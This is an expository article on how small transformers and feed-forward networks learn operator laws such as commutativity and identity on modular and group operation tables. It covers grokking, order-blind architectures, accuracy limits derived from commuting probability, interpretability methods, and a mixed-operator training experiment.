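# How transformers learn algebraic operator properties, and when they rely on shortcuts

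## Operator laws, the training tasks, and what counts as a shortcut

Neural networks can learn arithmetic from examples. A researcher trains a network on some of the sums in a small number system, along with their answers, and then tests it on sums that were not in its training data. Most of these experiments use a transformer small enough to train on a single processor. Transformers are the type of network that underlies current language models. The number system is also small enough for the researcher to check every possible sum.

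Much of this work concerns operator laws, which are rules that hold for all inputs of an operation. The best known is that a + b always equals b + a. A network that adds correctly gives the same answer to both, and it may have learned this law. But a network that cannot tell which number came first would also give the same answer to both, and it would do the same for subtraction, where the answers should differ.

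### The laws on a small table

Addition mod 5 uses only the numbers 0 to 4. When a sum reaches 5 or more, only its remainder on division by 5 counts, so 3 + 4 gives 2. The operation table lists the result a∘b for every pair, where ∘ stands for whichever operation is under discussion. For addition mod 5 it has 25 entries, with a at the left and b along the top:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
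| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

An operation is commutative if a∘b = b∘a for all a and b. The table of a commutative operation is symmetric across the diagonal from top left to bottom right, as the lecture notes in the University of Miami's *Definition of a Group* (2026) point out. Two equations with the same two operands in opposite order, such as 2 + 4 = 1 and 4 + 2 = 1 in addition mod 5, form a mirrored pair. The table for addition mod 5 has ten of these pairs, plus five entries on the diagonal, where both operands are the same.

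An identity element e satisfies e∘a = a∘e = a for every a. Here it is 0, whose row and column repeat the headings. The inverse of a is the element that gives e when combined with a in either order, so 2 and 3 are inverses of each other. Cancellation means that a∘x = a∘y only if x = y, and x∘a = y∘a only if x = y. In the table, this means that no number occurs twice in any row or column.

Associativity means that (a∘b)∘c = a∘(b∘c). For example, in addition modulo 5, (3 + 4) + 2 and 3 + (4 + 2) both equal 4. Associativity is much harder to see in the table than commutativity. Checking commutativity for one pair takes two look-ups, while checking associativity for one triple takes four, and there are 125 triples.

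A set with an associative operation, an identity element and an inverse for every element is a group. If the operation is also commutative, the group is abelian. Cancellation holds in every group, so a∘x = a∘y implies x = y. The section *Definitions and Examples* of Judson's algebra textbook proves this by combining both sides with the inverse of a on the left.

Subtraction mod 5 makes a useful contrast:

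| − | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **2** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| **3** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In subtraction modulo 5, 1 − 3 gives 3 while 3 − 1 gives 2, and swapping the operands changes the result for all ten pairs of distinct numbers. Subtraction still obeys cancellation, but zero is an identity only on the right (1 − 0 is 1, but 0 − 1 is 4), and the placement of brackets matters, since (1 − 1) − 1 is 4 and 1 − (1 − 1) is 1. If subtraction is harder for a network to learn than addition, the missing commutativity is therefore only one possible reason.

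The symmetries of an equilateral triangle give a cleaner comparison, because they form a group and lack only commutativity. There are six symmetries, made up of three rotations (including the identity, which leaves everything in place) and three reflections. Judson's section *Integer Equivalence Classes and Symmetries* works through an example. Let the rotation send corner A to B, B to C and C to A, and let the reflection leave A alone and swap B with C. Rotating first and then reflecting swaps A with C. Reflecting first and then rotating swaps A with B. Rotations commute with each other, and the identity commutes with everything, so of the 15 pairs of distinct symmetries, 6 give the same result in either order and 9 do not.

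### The training task

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for most later experiments. They gave each element of an operation table its own token, an arbitrary symbol with no internal structure, and wrote each entry of the table as an equation of five tokens: x, the operator, y, the equals sign and the answer. They trained the network on a random fraction of the equations, and it then had to fill in the rest of the table.

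Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, left out the operator, which carries no information when a network is trained on only one operation. Their input is "a b =", and the network predicts the answer at the equals sign. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 entries in the table for addition mod 113. This input format is now close to standard. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, gave their transformers the same three tokens for several families of groups. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, used the format for addition, subtraction and multiplication, also with 30% of the pairs for training.

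The network receives each number as an abstract token, so nothing in the input marks 3 as closer to 4 than to 90. Power and colleagues illustrate this with multiplication mod a prime p, leaving out zero. Every remaining number is a power of one suitably chosen number, and multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the multiplication table is the table for addition mod p − 1 with the symbols renamed. Mod 5, for instance, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3. A network that receives only abstract tokens cannot distinguish the two operations. It can learn about zero, or about order, only from the pattern of equations.

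When a random split puts 30% of the table in training, about 30% of the test equations have their mirror image in the training set. A network that memorized its training set and gave every mirror image the same answer would get roughly that share of the test right without being able to add. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) prevents this in one set-up by using only the 6,328 pairs in which a is greater than b. No pair's mirror image appears there, so the data contain no evidence about commutativity.

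### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a token embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that training adjusts and that is the same wherever the token appears. It then adds a position embedding, another vector that depends only on the token's place in the input. The token for 2 therefore enters as t₂ + p₁ in first place and t₂ + p₂ in second. Without position embeddings, "2 4 =" and "4 2 =" would consist of the same three vectors in a different order.

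Attention then moves information between positions. The network computes a query vector q at the equals sign, and a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ at each position i that the equals sign can attend to. The dot product q·kᵢ measures how relevant position i is. The softmax function converts these dot products into positive weights wᵢ that sum to one, and attention outputs the weighted sum of the values, Σ wᵢvᵢ. A feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately. The output layer turns the vector at the equals sign into one score, or logit, for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the prediction. The network of Nanda and colleagues has a single layer of attention, with four attention mechanisms ("heads") in parallel, followed by one feed-forward layer of 512 units.

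Attention computes a weighted sum, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) states the consequence as a theorem: attention without position information treats its input as a set, at least where every position can attend to every other. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, qualifies this for transformers like those discussed here, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. With one layer and no position embeddings, the output at the last position is still the same for every order of the inputs. With two layers, the output can depend on the order, because after the first layer the vector at the second token blends both operands while the vector at the first token does not, and the next layer can use this difference. Removing the position embeddings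 from the one-layer network of Nanda and colleagues would therefore make it order-blind, meaning that its output could not depend on which operand came first, whatever the operator. Removing them from the two-layer network of Power and colleagues would not make that network order-blind.

Some experiments use a plain feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron, in place of a transformer. The way this network combines the operands affects whether it has to learn commutativity. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) and *Two Speeds of Learning*, the perceptron first adds the two operand embeddings, so its answers to a∘b and b∘a match by design. Kvinge and colleagues instead concatenate the operands, so their perceptrons receive (a, b) and (b, a) as unrelated inputs. They note that transformers have an advantage over these perceptrons in learning commutativity, because a transformer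 uses the same token embedding for an operand in either position.

### Grokking

Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division mod 97. It fitted the training equations almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps, but made very little progress on the withheld equations before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get them right. They called this late jump in test accuracy grokking. It typically occurs when the training set is barely large enough; with more data, training and test accuracy rise more or less together. Nanda and colleagues examined the internals of their network during the delay and found a more gradual change. The network first memorizes, then gradually builds a mechanism that generalizes, and test accuracy rises sharply only when weight decay, a constant pull of the weights towards zero, removes the memorized part. *The Discrete-Log Clock*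 (2026) reports a similar delay for multiplication mod 113, where the network memorized the training set by about epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and the test error fell between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. The cause of grokking is still unsettled. The networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without regularization such as weight decay, yet Power and colleagues produced their most dramatic example without weight decay, and *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) proposes another explanation. Whatever the cause, a network can give the same answer to 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 for one reason early in training and for a different reason later.

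### Looking inside: probes and patching

A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the vectors it computes on the way to an answer, to test whether some piece of information can be read from them. A probe could test, for example, whether the vector at the equals sign still reveals which operand came first. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, warn against inferring too much from the mere presence of information. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), for instance, probes could read the nesting depth of brackets from a transformer's activations, but deleting the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on what the network did. A failed linear probe is not conclusive either, because the information may be there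 in a form that no linear classifier can extract (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information it stores. In the procedure described by Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a researcher saves the network's activations on one input, runs it on a second input with some activations replaced by the saved ones, and checks how the output changes. For example, in a network trained on subtraction mod 5, the saved run might be "1 3 =" and the second run "3 1 =". If replacing one vector changes the answer from 2 to 3, that vector carries enough of the difference between the two inputs to determine the answer. Copying activations from a run with the desired answer into one without it tests whether they are sufficient for that answer, and copying in the other direction tests whether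 they are necessary. Neither result implies the other, and both hold only for the kinds of inputs the researcher tried. When the operation is commutative, a correct network gives the same answer to both members of a mirrored pair, so a patch between them can't be judged by whether it changes one run's answer to the other's. The patch can still produce a different answer. Copying the input vector in first place from "2 4 =" into the run on "4 2 =" turns the input into "2 2 =", and a correct network for addition mod 5 then answers 4 instead of 1.

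### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. For operator laws, we can define a shortcut a little more narrowly, as a procedure that gives right answers on the data at hand without following the law or computation that makes them right in general. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses the word differently, for networks that replace a long step-by-step computation with a few parallel layers, and these shortcuts can be perfectly correct.

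The best reason to count ignoring operand order as a shortcut comes from Chang, Lin and Wu (2024). *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models* describes a "trivial solution" in which the position embeddings are all zero and the token for the identity element also has a zero vector. Commutativity and the identity law then hold because of how the network encodes the operands, regardless of the operator. The same network fails on a non-commutative operator, because its degenerate representation has lost the operands' positions, which the general task needs. On addition alone, ignoring order never causes an error, so one could argue that a network that does this has fully learned that addition is commutative. Power and colleagues had already suspected something similar when they found that symmetric operations tend to need less training data, and remarked that a transformer can easily learn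 such operations by ignoring its position embeddings.

### Four explanations of a symmetric answer

Suppose that a network answers 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 with the same, correct number. It may have memorized both equations. It may compute sums correctly, in which case the answers agree because both are right. It may have learned a rule specific to the operator, so that what it knows about 2 + 4 carries over to 4 + 2. Or it may ignore order altogether. The observations that would tell these apart look roughly like this, taking each explanation in its pure form and a network trained on both addition and subtraction:

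| Explanation | 2 + 4 in training, 4 + 2 withheld | 2 + 4 and 4 + 2 both withheld | 1 − 3 and 3 − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized both | No better than a guess on 4 + 2 | No better than a guess | Right if both were in training |
| Computes the operation | Right | Right | Right, even if withheld |
| Rule specific to + | Right | Alike, but right only by luck | Free to differ |
| Ignores order | Right | Alike, but right only by luck | Always alike, so at least one is wrong |

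Memorization is the easiest to detect because it fails on examples withheld from training, but it is easy to miss if one measures only agreement. Kvinge and colleagues warn that a look-up table with every answer right gives matching answers on every mirrored pair, such as 1 + 3 and 3 + 1. They therefore also compare pairs that merely have the same result, such as 1 + 3 and 2 + 2. If a network's answers agree because it computes sums, mirrored pairs should agree no more often than these other pairs. Extra agreement between mirrored pairs, especially where both answers are wrong, points to a rule or to order-blindness.

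Chang and colleagues excluded computation more directly by making it impossible. They invented an operator ⊕ that gives each collection of inputs a random result, which stays the same when the inputs are reordered. Unless it guesses, a network can answer an unseen arrangement only by reusing the answer to an arrangement of the same inputs seen in training. A network that always ignores order could also reuse answers this way, so they trained the same network on non-commutative operators as well. If it succeeded on both kinds of operator, the natural explanation would be that it had learned the operator-specific rule.

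The explanations can also combine. An order-blind perceptron can compute the correct sum after adding its two embeddings, or it can memorize one answer for the unordered pair of 2 and 4. In the usual "a b =" format, which has no operator token, a network trained only on addition cannot be tested on subtraction, and its answers alone do not show whether it would have kept track of order had the task required it. Its logits provide a little more information. For each possible answer, an order-blind network produces the same score for "2 4 =" and "4 2 =", up to rounding error. If the top answer is the same but other scores differ, some information about order has reached the output.

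## What a network that ignores operand order can and cannot compute

An order-blind network gives the same answer for two operands in either order. It can therefore fill in any operation table that is symmetric across the diagonal, but it must make mistakes on any other table. The minimum number of mistakes depends only on the table, so we can calculate it before training. Whether a network is order-blind depends on how it combines its operands, and the simplest way is to add them.

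### Adding the two embeddings

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, study a toy model that does this. The model looks up a trainable vector for each operand, adds the two vectors, and passes the sum to a multilayer perceptron called the decoder:

(a, b) ↦ Dec(E_a + E_b)

Since E_a + E_b = E_b + E_a, the decoder receives the same input for a∘b and b∘a, so it gives the same output for both, whatever its weights. The data have the same symmetry, and Liu and colleagues count i + j and j + i as a single example, so their table for p numbers has p(p + 1)/2 entries instead of p².

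This restriction does not limit which commutative operations a network can compute. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem that any function of two inputs that ignores their order can be written as ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂)) for suitable functions ρ and φ. For example, multiplication of positive numbers is exp(ln x₁ + ln x₂). For a finite table on the numbers 0 to 4, the network can use the one-dimensional embeddings 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each unordered pair then has a different sum (2 and 4 give 4 + 16 = 20, and no other pair does), so a large enough decoder can map each pair to any answer.

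With those embeddings the decoder has to memorize, because what it learns about one pair doesn't help with another. Evenly spaced embeddings, with E_k = k, ignore order too, but they help the network add. The embeddings of 2 and 4 sum to 6, as do those of 3 and 3, so a decoder that has learned 3 + 3 = 1 in addition mod 5 also gets 2 + 4 right. Liu and colleagues call such an equality, E_i + E_j = E_m + E_n, a parallelogram. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9 with one-dimensional embeddings, they predicted each trained network's accuracy from the parallelograms alone, and the predictions agreed well with the measured accuracy.

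A model that ignores operand order loses information that subtraction needs. From the unordered pair of 1 and 3, a decoder can narrow the difference mod 5 to 2 or 3, but it cannot determine which, because that depends on which operand came first.

### One layer of attention without positions

A one-layer transformer with zero position embeddings has the same limitation. Take the input "a b =", with the answer read at the equals sign. The query q at that position depends only on the equals sign, and each token's key and value depend only on the token. Writing s_a for q·k_a, and likewise for the other tokens, the output of attention is

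(e^{s_a} v_a + e^{s_b} v_b + e^{s_=} v_=) / (e^{s_a} + e^{s_b} + e^{s_=})

In every attention head, swapping a and b only reorders the terms in the two sums. The network then adds back the original vector of the equals sign (a residual connection), and the feed-forward and output layers work on the resulting vector alone, so all the logits are the same for both orders. Unlike in the toy model, the weight on a depends on b, because b appears in the denominator, but the result is still symmetric.

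*Position Coupling* (2024) proves more generally that a one-layer transformer of this kind, with any number of heads and no position encoding, predicts the same next token for any two inputs that contain the same tokens and end in the same token. The paper studies numbers written out in digits, where the consequences are much worse. Such a network cannot distinguish 12 + 34 from 21 + 34, so it fails at addition even though addition is commutative. Its accuracy can be at most 6.2% for three-digit numbers, 1% for four digits and 0.13% for five. In the operation-table experiments, each operand is a single token, so the only confusion that matters is between a∘b and b∘a.

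A network can ignore operand order even if its position embeddings are non-zero. If we leave aside normalization layers, which rescale vectors, the positions make no difference when q·W_k(p₁ − p₂) = 0 and W_v(p₁ − p₂) = 0 in every head, where q is the query, p₁ and p₂ are the operands' position embeddings, and W_k and W_v are the matrices that produce keys and values. If attention is also uniform, the second condition is unnecessary, because the output contains p₁ and p₂ in equal amounts whichever operand comes first. So non-zero position embeddings in a trained network don't prove that it uses order.

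### How a causal mask brings order back

If a transformer has no position information and every position can attend to every other, adding layers does not help it detect operand order. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that reordering the input tokens of such a transformer reorders its output vectors in the same way. Each layer preserves this property, so at any depth the vector at the equals sign is the same for "2 4 =" and "4 2 =".

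The transformers in these experiments usually have a causal mask, which hides later positions from earlier ones. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) lists masking alongside position embeddings as one of the two common ways to recover order. A small calculation shows how it works. Let **a**, **b** and **e** be the vectors of the two operands and the equals sign, and suppose that attention simply averages whatever each position can attend to, with no other processing. After one layer, the input "a b =" gives:

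| Position | Vector after layer 1 |
|---|---|
| First operand | **a** |
| Second operand | (**a** + **b**)/2 |
| Equals sign | (**a** + **b** + **e**)/3 |

The vector at the equals sign is still symmetric, which is why a single layer is not enough. The second layer averages all three rows, and the vector at the equals sign becomes

(11**a** + 5**b** + 2**e**)/18

The first operand's coefficient is now more than twice the second's, because all three first-layer averages include the first operand. For "b a =" the coefficients 11 and 5 swap. The outputs for the two orders differ by (**a** − **b**)/3, and later parts of the network can use that difference. Without the mask, all three positions would hold (**a** + **b** + **e**)/3 after the first layer, and averaging again would not change them.

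Trained networks do exploit this. Irie cites 2019 experiments in which language models with 12, 24 and 42 layers performed well without position encodings. They could hardly have done so if they had treated sentences as unordered collections of words.

A causal mask allows the output to depend on order but does not guarantee that it will. If each position attends only to itself in the first layer, the second layer receives the same unordered set of vectors as before, and its output at the equals sign is symmetric again. The two-layer network of Power and colleagues could therefore become insensitive to operand order only if it avoided the asymmetry that the mask can create and also ignored its position embeddings.

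### Weights that respect commutativity and the identity

The toy model and the one-layer transformer without positions ignore operand order for every operator. Chang and colleagues try to prove a stronger claim, that a transformer with working position embeddings can ignore order for commutative operators while still distinguishing order for other operators. They write down explicit weights and check the result.

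The input has M operands, separated by operator tokens and followed by an equals sign, which makes 2M tokens. Each token's embedding has a word part and a position part placed side by side, [w_i, p_m], instead of added together. All the word and position vectors are orthogonal to one another. The proof for commutativity uses a single attention layer with these settings:

- The query and key matrices are zero and their biases are all ones, so every position gets the same score and attention is uniform.
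- The value matrix is the identity matrix, so attention averages the embeddings themselves.
- Zero vectors pad every input to a fixed length L, so each token has weight 1/L however many operands there are.
- The position part of "+" is −∞, meaning the lowest number that the computer can represent.

After attention, the vector at the equals sign is [(1/L) Σ w, −∞], where the sum runs over all the tokens, so it doesn't depend on the order of the operands. Because the word vectors are orthogonal, the sum still records how many times each operand occurs, which is all a later layer needs to look up the answer.

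For the identity element z₀, Chang and colleagues divide the embeddings into three parts. An ordinary operand is [w_i, 0, p_m], the identity is [0, w₀, p_m], and "+" is [0, −∞, −∞]. Inserting z₀ and an extra "+" adds nothing to the first part, and the other two parts stay at −∞ whatever z₀ contributes. The vector at the equals sign is therefore the same with and without z₀. This works only with padding, because without it attention would average over 10 tokens for five operands and 12 after the insertion, which would shrink the first part by a sixth.

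The commutativity theorem states that the invariance holds only for commutative operators, but the weights in its proof do not achieve this. If we replace "+" with an operator whose position part is an ordinary vector, attention is still uniform, so the position part of the result is (1/L) Σ p_m. The operands occupy the same set of positions in any order, so this sum does not change. The layer therefore ignores order for every operator, which is the same fault that Chang and colleagues find in the trivial solution with zero position embeddings.

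A deeper network could probably close the gap. Suppose residual connections carry each token's own vector to a second layer. With "+" in the input, −∞ would have erased the position parts everywhere. With another operator, they would survive, and the second layer could use them to determine which operand came first. The proof does not include this step. The identity construction doesn't need it, because with an operator that lacks the −∞ entries, w₀ stays visible in the middle part and inserting z₀ changes the vector.

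Even a complete construction would show only that suitable weights exist, and training may find different ones or none. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many other settings would work, and they assume that training can reach such weights. It is unlikely to reach these particular ones, because they train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with its weights reset. GPT-2 normalizes its vectors before each attention and feed-forward layer, and normalizing a vector with an entry as extreme as −∞ would erase the differences between the word parts. Their training experiment, on commutative and non-commutative operators together, is therefore much better evidence about what networks learn than the proof is.

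### The accuracy limit

Suppose that a fraction c of the ordered pairs in an operation table commute, counting the diagonal, where both operands are the same. A symmetric predictor can get all of these right. The remaining pairs come in twos, (a, b) and (b, a), which have different correct answers. The predictor gives both the same answer, so it gets at most one of them right. Its accuracy on the full table is therefore at most

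c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

A look-up table that stores one of the two correct answers for each unordered pair reaches this limit exactly.

In subtraction mod 97, a − b = b − a means that 2(a − b) = 0, which requires a = b because 97 is odd. So 97 of the 9,409 ordered pairs commute, c is 1/97, and the limit is about 50.5%. The limit doesn't depend on how nearly symmetric a formula looks. Power and colleagues include both x² + xy + y² and x² + xy + y² + x mod 97 among their tasks. The first is symmetric, so its limit is 100%. In the second, swapping the operands changes the result by x − y, so only pairs with x = y commute and the limit is again about 50.5%.

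For a group, c can be found by counting conjugacy classes instead of checking every pair. Two elements g and h are in the same class if h = xgx⁻¹ for some element x. In a group of n elements, the number that commute with g is n divided by the size of g's class. Adding this up over all the members of one class gives n, so k classes give kn commuting pairs out of n², and c = k/n. According to *Hultman Numbers and Generalized Commuting Probability in Finite Groups* (2014), Gustafson proved this formula in 1973.

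D3, the symmetry group of the equilateral triangle, has six elements in three classes: the identity, the two other rotations, and the three reflections. This gives c = 3/6. The square's group, D4, has eight elements in five classes, and the pentagon's group, D5, has ten elements in four. S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, has seven classes, one for each way of writing 5 as a sum of positive whole numbers.

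| Operation | Ordered pairs | Commuting pairs | c | Limit (1 + c)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction mod 97 | 9,409 | 97 | 1/97 | 50.5% |
| D3 (triangle) | 36 | 18 | 1/2 | 75% |
| D4 (square) | 64 | 40 | 5/8 | 81.25% |
| D5 (pentagon) | 100 | 40 | 2/5 | 70% |
| S5 | 14,400 | 840 | 7/120 | 52.9% |

No non-abelian group is more favourable to a symmetric predictor than D4. Sen's *Commuting Probability of Finite Groups (Extended)* (2023) proves that c is at most 5/8 in any such group. The elements that commute with everything make up at most a quarter of the group, and each of the others commutes with at most half of it, so c is at most 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/2. For the groups of all rearrangements of n objects, c falls quickly towards zero as n grows, and the limit falls towards 50%. For the symmetries of regular polygons, Sen shows that c approaches 1/4 as the number of sides grows, which puts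 the limit near 62.5%.

These limits are far above chance. Random guessing on D3 is right one time in six, but a network with no information about operand order could reach 70%. An accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't show that a network uses order, whereas an accuracy above the limit does.

An order-blind network has different accuracy limits on the full table, the training set and the test set. Suppose that a fraction c of the ordered pairs commute and that the training set is a random fraction f of all ordered pairs. When the training set contains both orders of a pair that does not commute, the network gets at least one of them wrong, so its training accuracy is on average at most c + (1 − c)(1 − f/2). If it reaches that limit, its test accuracy is on average at most c + (1 − c)(1 − f)/2, because it answers any test equation whose mirror image is in the training set with the mirror image's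 answer, which is wrong if the pair does not commute. For subtraction mod 97 with half the table in training, these limits are about 75.3% and 25.8%.

An order-blind network would therefore fail to fit its training data, and this failure would be visible before any grokking. The networks that Power and colleagues trained on S5 reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 updates under every optimization method tried, while an order-blind network trained on half of the S5 table could reach only about 76.5%. So these networks were already using order when they had done little more than memorize. Training accuracy doesn't show whether the networks that the same researchers trained on addition used order, because an order-blind network can fit every addition example.

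The training loss gives a similar signal. Networks of this kind output a probability for each answer, and the usual cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct one. For a pair that does not commute, an order-blind network does best by giving each of the two possible answers a probability of one half. Its average loss on the full table therefore cannot fall below (1 − c) ln 2, which is about 0.69 for subtraction mod 97.

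### Separate embeddings for the two operands

To exceed the limit, a network has to treat the left and right operands differently before it combines them. Adding position vectors to the toy model of Liu and colleagues would not be enough, because (E_a + p₁) + (E_b + p₂) = (E_b + p₁) + (E_a + p₂). The usual solution for plain feed-forward networks is to give each element two embeddings, one for the left operand and one for the right.

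He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, adopt this design for exactly that reason. They wanted to prove what a network learns when it trains on an arbitrary finite group, including the non-abelian ones. Their network has M neurons, and its score for the answer g, given the operands g₁ and g₂, is

(1/M) Σ_m a_m ξ_m(g) (θ¹_m(g₁) + θ²_m(g₂))²

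Here θ¹_m and θ²_m are neuron m's embeddings for the left and right operands, ξ_m(g) is the neuron's weight on the answer g, and a_m is a positive scaling factor. Expanding the square gives θ¹_m(g₁)² + θ²_m(g₂)² + 2θ¹_m(g₁)θ²_m(g₂), and only the last term involves both operands. If the two embeddings were the same, the whole expression would be symmetric. The network would then be a special case of Dec(E_a + E_b) and could not exceed 75% accuracy on D3, however long it trained. Because the embeddings are separate, the network can represent the operation. He and colleagues prove that each neuron in this network settles on a single irreducible representation of the group.

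On an abelian group, one shared embedding would be enough for both operands, but training does not make the left and right embeddings converge. He and colleagues found that in each neuron the two embeddings become waves with the same frequency but independent phases. A single neuron therefore generally responds differently to (g₁, g₂) and (g₂, g₁), and the scores become symmetric only when many neurons are added together. This network has to learn commutativity through training, and its training set was the complete table, which contains both orders of every pair.

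A one-layer transformer can either use operand order or ignore it. It has one token embedding per element, but its attention heads can weight positions differently. If one head attends only to the first operand and another only to the second, and each has its own value matrix, the equals sign receives the equivalent of separate embeddings for the first and second operands. If position makes no difference to any head, the network is order-blind.

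For the group of permutations of three objects, which is isomorphic to D3, Liu and colleagues replaced each embedding vector with a trainable 3 × 3 matrix and the sum with a matrix product, so the decoder receives E_a E_b. Matrix multiplication depends on order, so this model can represent the whole table. The design also builds in part of the solution, because any group's elements can be represented by matrices whose products follow the group operation. The network only needs to learn which matrices to use.

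Even so, fewer new equations follow from the training equations in the matrix model than in the additive one. With vectors, two parallelograms are enough to deduce a third. If E_a + E_d = E_b + E_c and E_c + E_f = E_d + E_e, then adding the equations and cancelling gives E_a + E_f = E_b + E_e. Matrix factors cannot be rearranged this way, and Liu and colleagues show that the corresponding deduction needs three known equalities instead of two. A non-commutative group can therefore require more training data even when the network can tell its operands apart.

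## Training one network on commutative and non-commutative operators together

If a network has to track order for one operator but still gives the same answer when a sum is rearranged, the reason is specific to sums. Chang and colleagues used this idea in an experiment presented at a 2025 workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR. They trained a single network on two operators that obey commutativity and the identity law and on three that do not. They then tested whether the network applied the laws only where they hold.

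### How the equations are split

The operands are the numbers mod n, with one token per number. Chang and colleagues ran the experiment for n = 7, 11 and 13. Most expressions have M = 6 operands with the operator's token between neighbours, such as 6 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 2 mod 7. The network has to produce the answer after the equals sign without intermediate steps.

With six operands, the test of commutativity is whether reordering them leaves the answer unchanged. Strictly, an unchanged answer also requires associativity. For example, |a − b| is commutative, but evaluated from left to right it gives 1 for the operands 3, 1, 1 and 3 for 1, 1, 3.

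The split depends on multisets, which are collections in which repeats count but order does not. For some multisets, such as {3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6}, all the sampled arrangements go into the training set, so the network can learn from them that order does not affect a sum. For others, such as {2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6}, only one arrangement goes into the training set (6 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 5 + 2 = 3), and the rest go into the test set. In a small sample data set that Chang and colleagues print in full, the training set has four to ten arrangements of each of five multisets, but only one arrangement of each of six others. The test set has five to nine more arrangements of each of those six. A network can therefore answer every test equation by reusing an answer from training, provided it recognizes the same numbers in a new order.

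The identity test starts from a base equation with five non-zero operands, such as 5 + 2 + 5 + 2 + 3 = 3. Inserting 0 at each of the six possible places gives six longer equations with the same answer. All six go into the same set, either training or test, and the base equation is always in the training set.

### The five operators

The results of ⊕ are random, so they can't be predicted by arithmetic on the operands. They come from a separate set of tokens, r₀ to r₆ for n = 7. Each multiset of operands has one result, and inserting 0 does not change it.

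Order matters for the other three operators. The operator ◁ returns its left operand and ▷ its right operand, so a chain of six numbers returns the first or the last. The operator ⊖ counts how many times a walk forward from a to b, around a circle of the numbers mod n, arrives at 0. The walk goes all the way round if a and b are equal, so a ⊖ b is one if b ≤ a and zero if b > a. A longer expression adds up these counts for each pair of neighbours, which gives the number of places where the next operand is no larger than the one before. In 6 ⊖ 3 ⊖ 5 ⊖ 3 ⊖ 5 ⊖ 2 this happens three times, at 6 to 3, 5 to 3 and 5 to 2.

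Here are the two examples for n = 7 under all five operators:

| Operator | 6 3 5 3 5 2 (training) | 2 3 3 5 5 6 (test) | 5 2 5 2 3 (training) | 0 5 2 5 2 3 (test) | 5 2 5 2 3 0 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ⊕ | r₄ | r₄ | r₅ | r₅ | r₅ |
| ⊖ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ◁ | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| ▷ | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The network can reuse the training answer for the test equation when the operator is + or ⊕. With the other operators, that answer would be wrong for the rearranged expression and for at least one of the two expressions with 0.

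An order-blind network gives the same answer to every arrangement of the same numbers, which limits its accuracy. The multiset {2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6} has 180 arrangements. Under ⊖, 93 of them give 3, the most common result, so the network can get at most 52% right. Under ◁ or ▷ the limit is one third, because no number appears more than twice among the six.

These limits apply no matter what makes the network order-blind. This matters because Chang and colleagues' network is a reset GPT-2 with a causal mask and several layers, and the trivial solution they set out to prevent would not by itself make it order-blind.

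The controls are weaker for the identity law. Although ▷ has no two-sided identity, 0 ▷ b = b for every b, so inserting 0 changes the result only at the end. A network that tracked order but always ignored 0 would get five of every six insertions right under ▷. Half of the test equations for ▷ contain no 0, so its accuracy on that operator would be about 92%. The same calculation holds for ◁, where 0 matters only at the start. The operator ⊖ is a stricter control, since three of the six insertions in the example above change the result.

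### Accuracy by operator and law

Chang and colleagues varied the amount of training data with a scale K. At a given scale, the data set has K equations for each combination of + or ⊕ with commutativity or identity, and 2K equations for each of ⊖, ◁ and ▷. That makes 10K in total. They kept the test set at K = 1,000 and varied the training set from K = 100 to K = 30,000, or from 1,000 to 300,000 equations. For all three values of n, the network eventually exceeded 99% test accuracy on every task, but the tasks needed very different amounts of data:

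| Task | Test accuracy reached | Training scale needed |
|---|---|---|
| ◁ and ▷ | 99% | The smallest of all the tasks |
| ⊖ | About 100% | K around 1,000 |
| Identity under + and ⊕ | About 100% | K around 1,000 |
| Commutativity under + and ⊕ | Over 99% | K between 10,000 and 20,000 |

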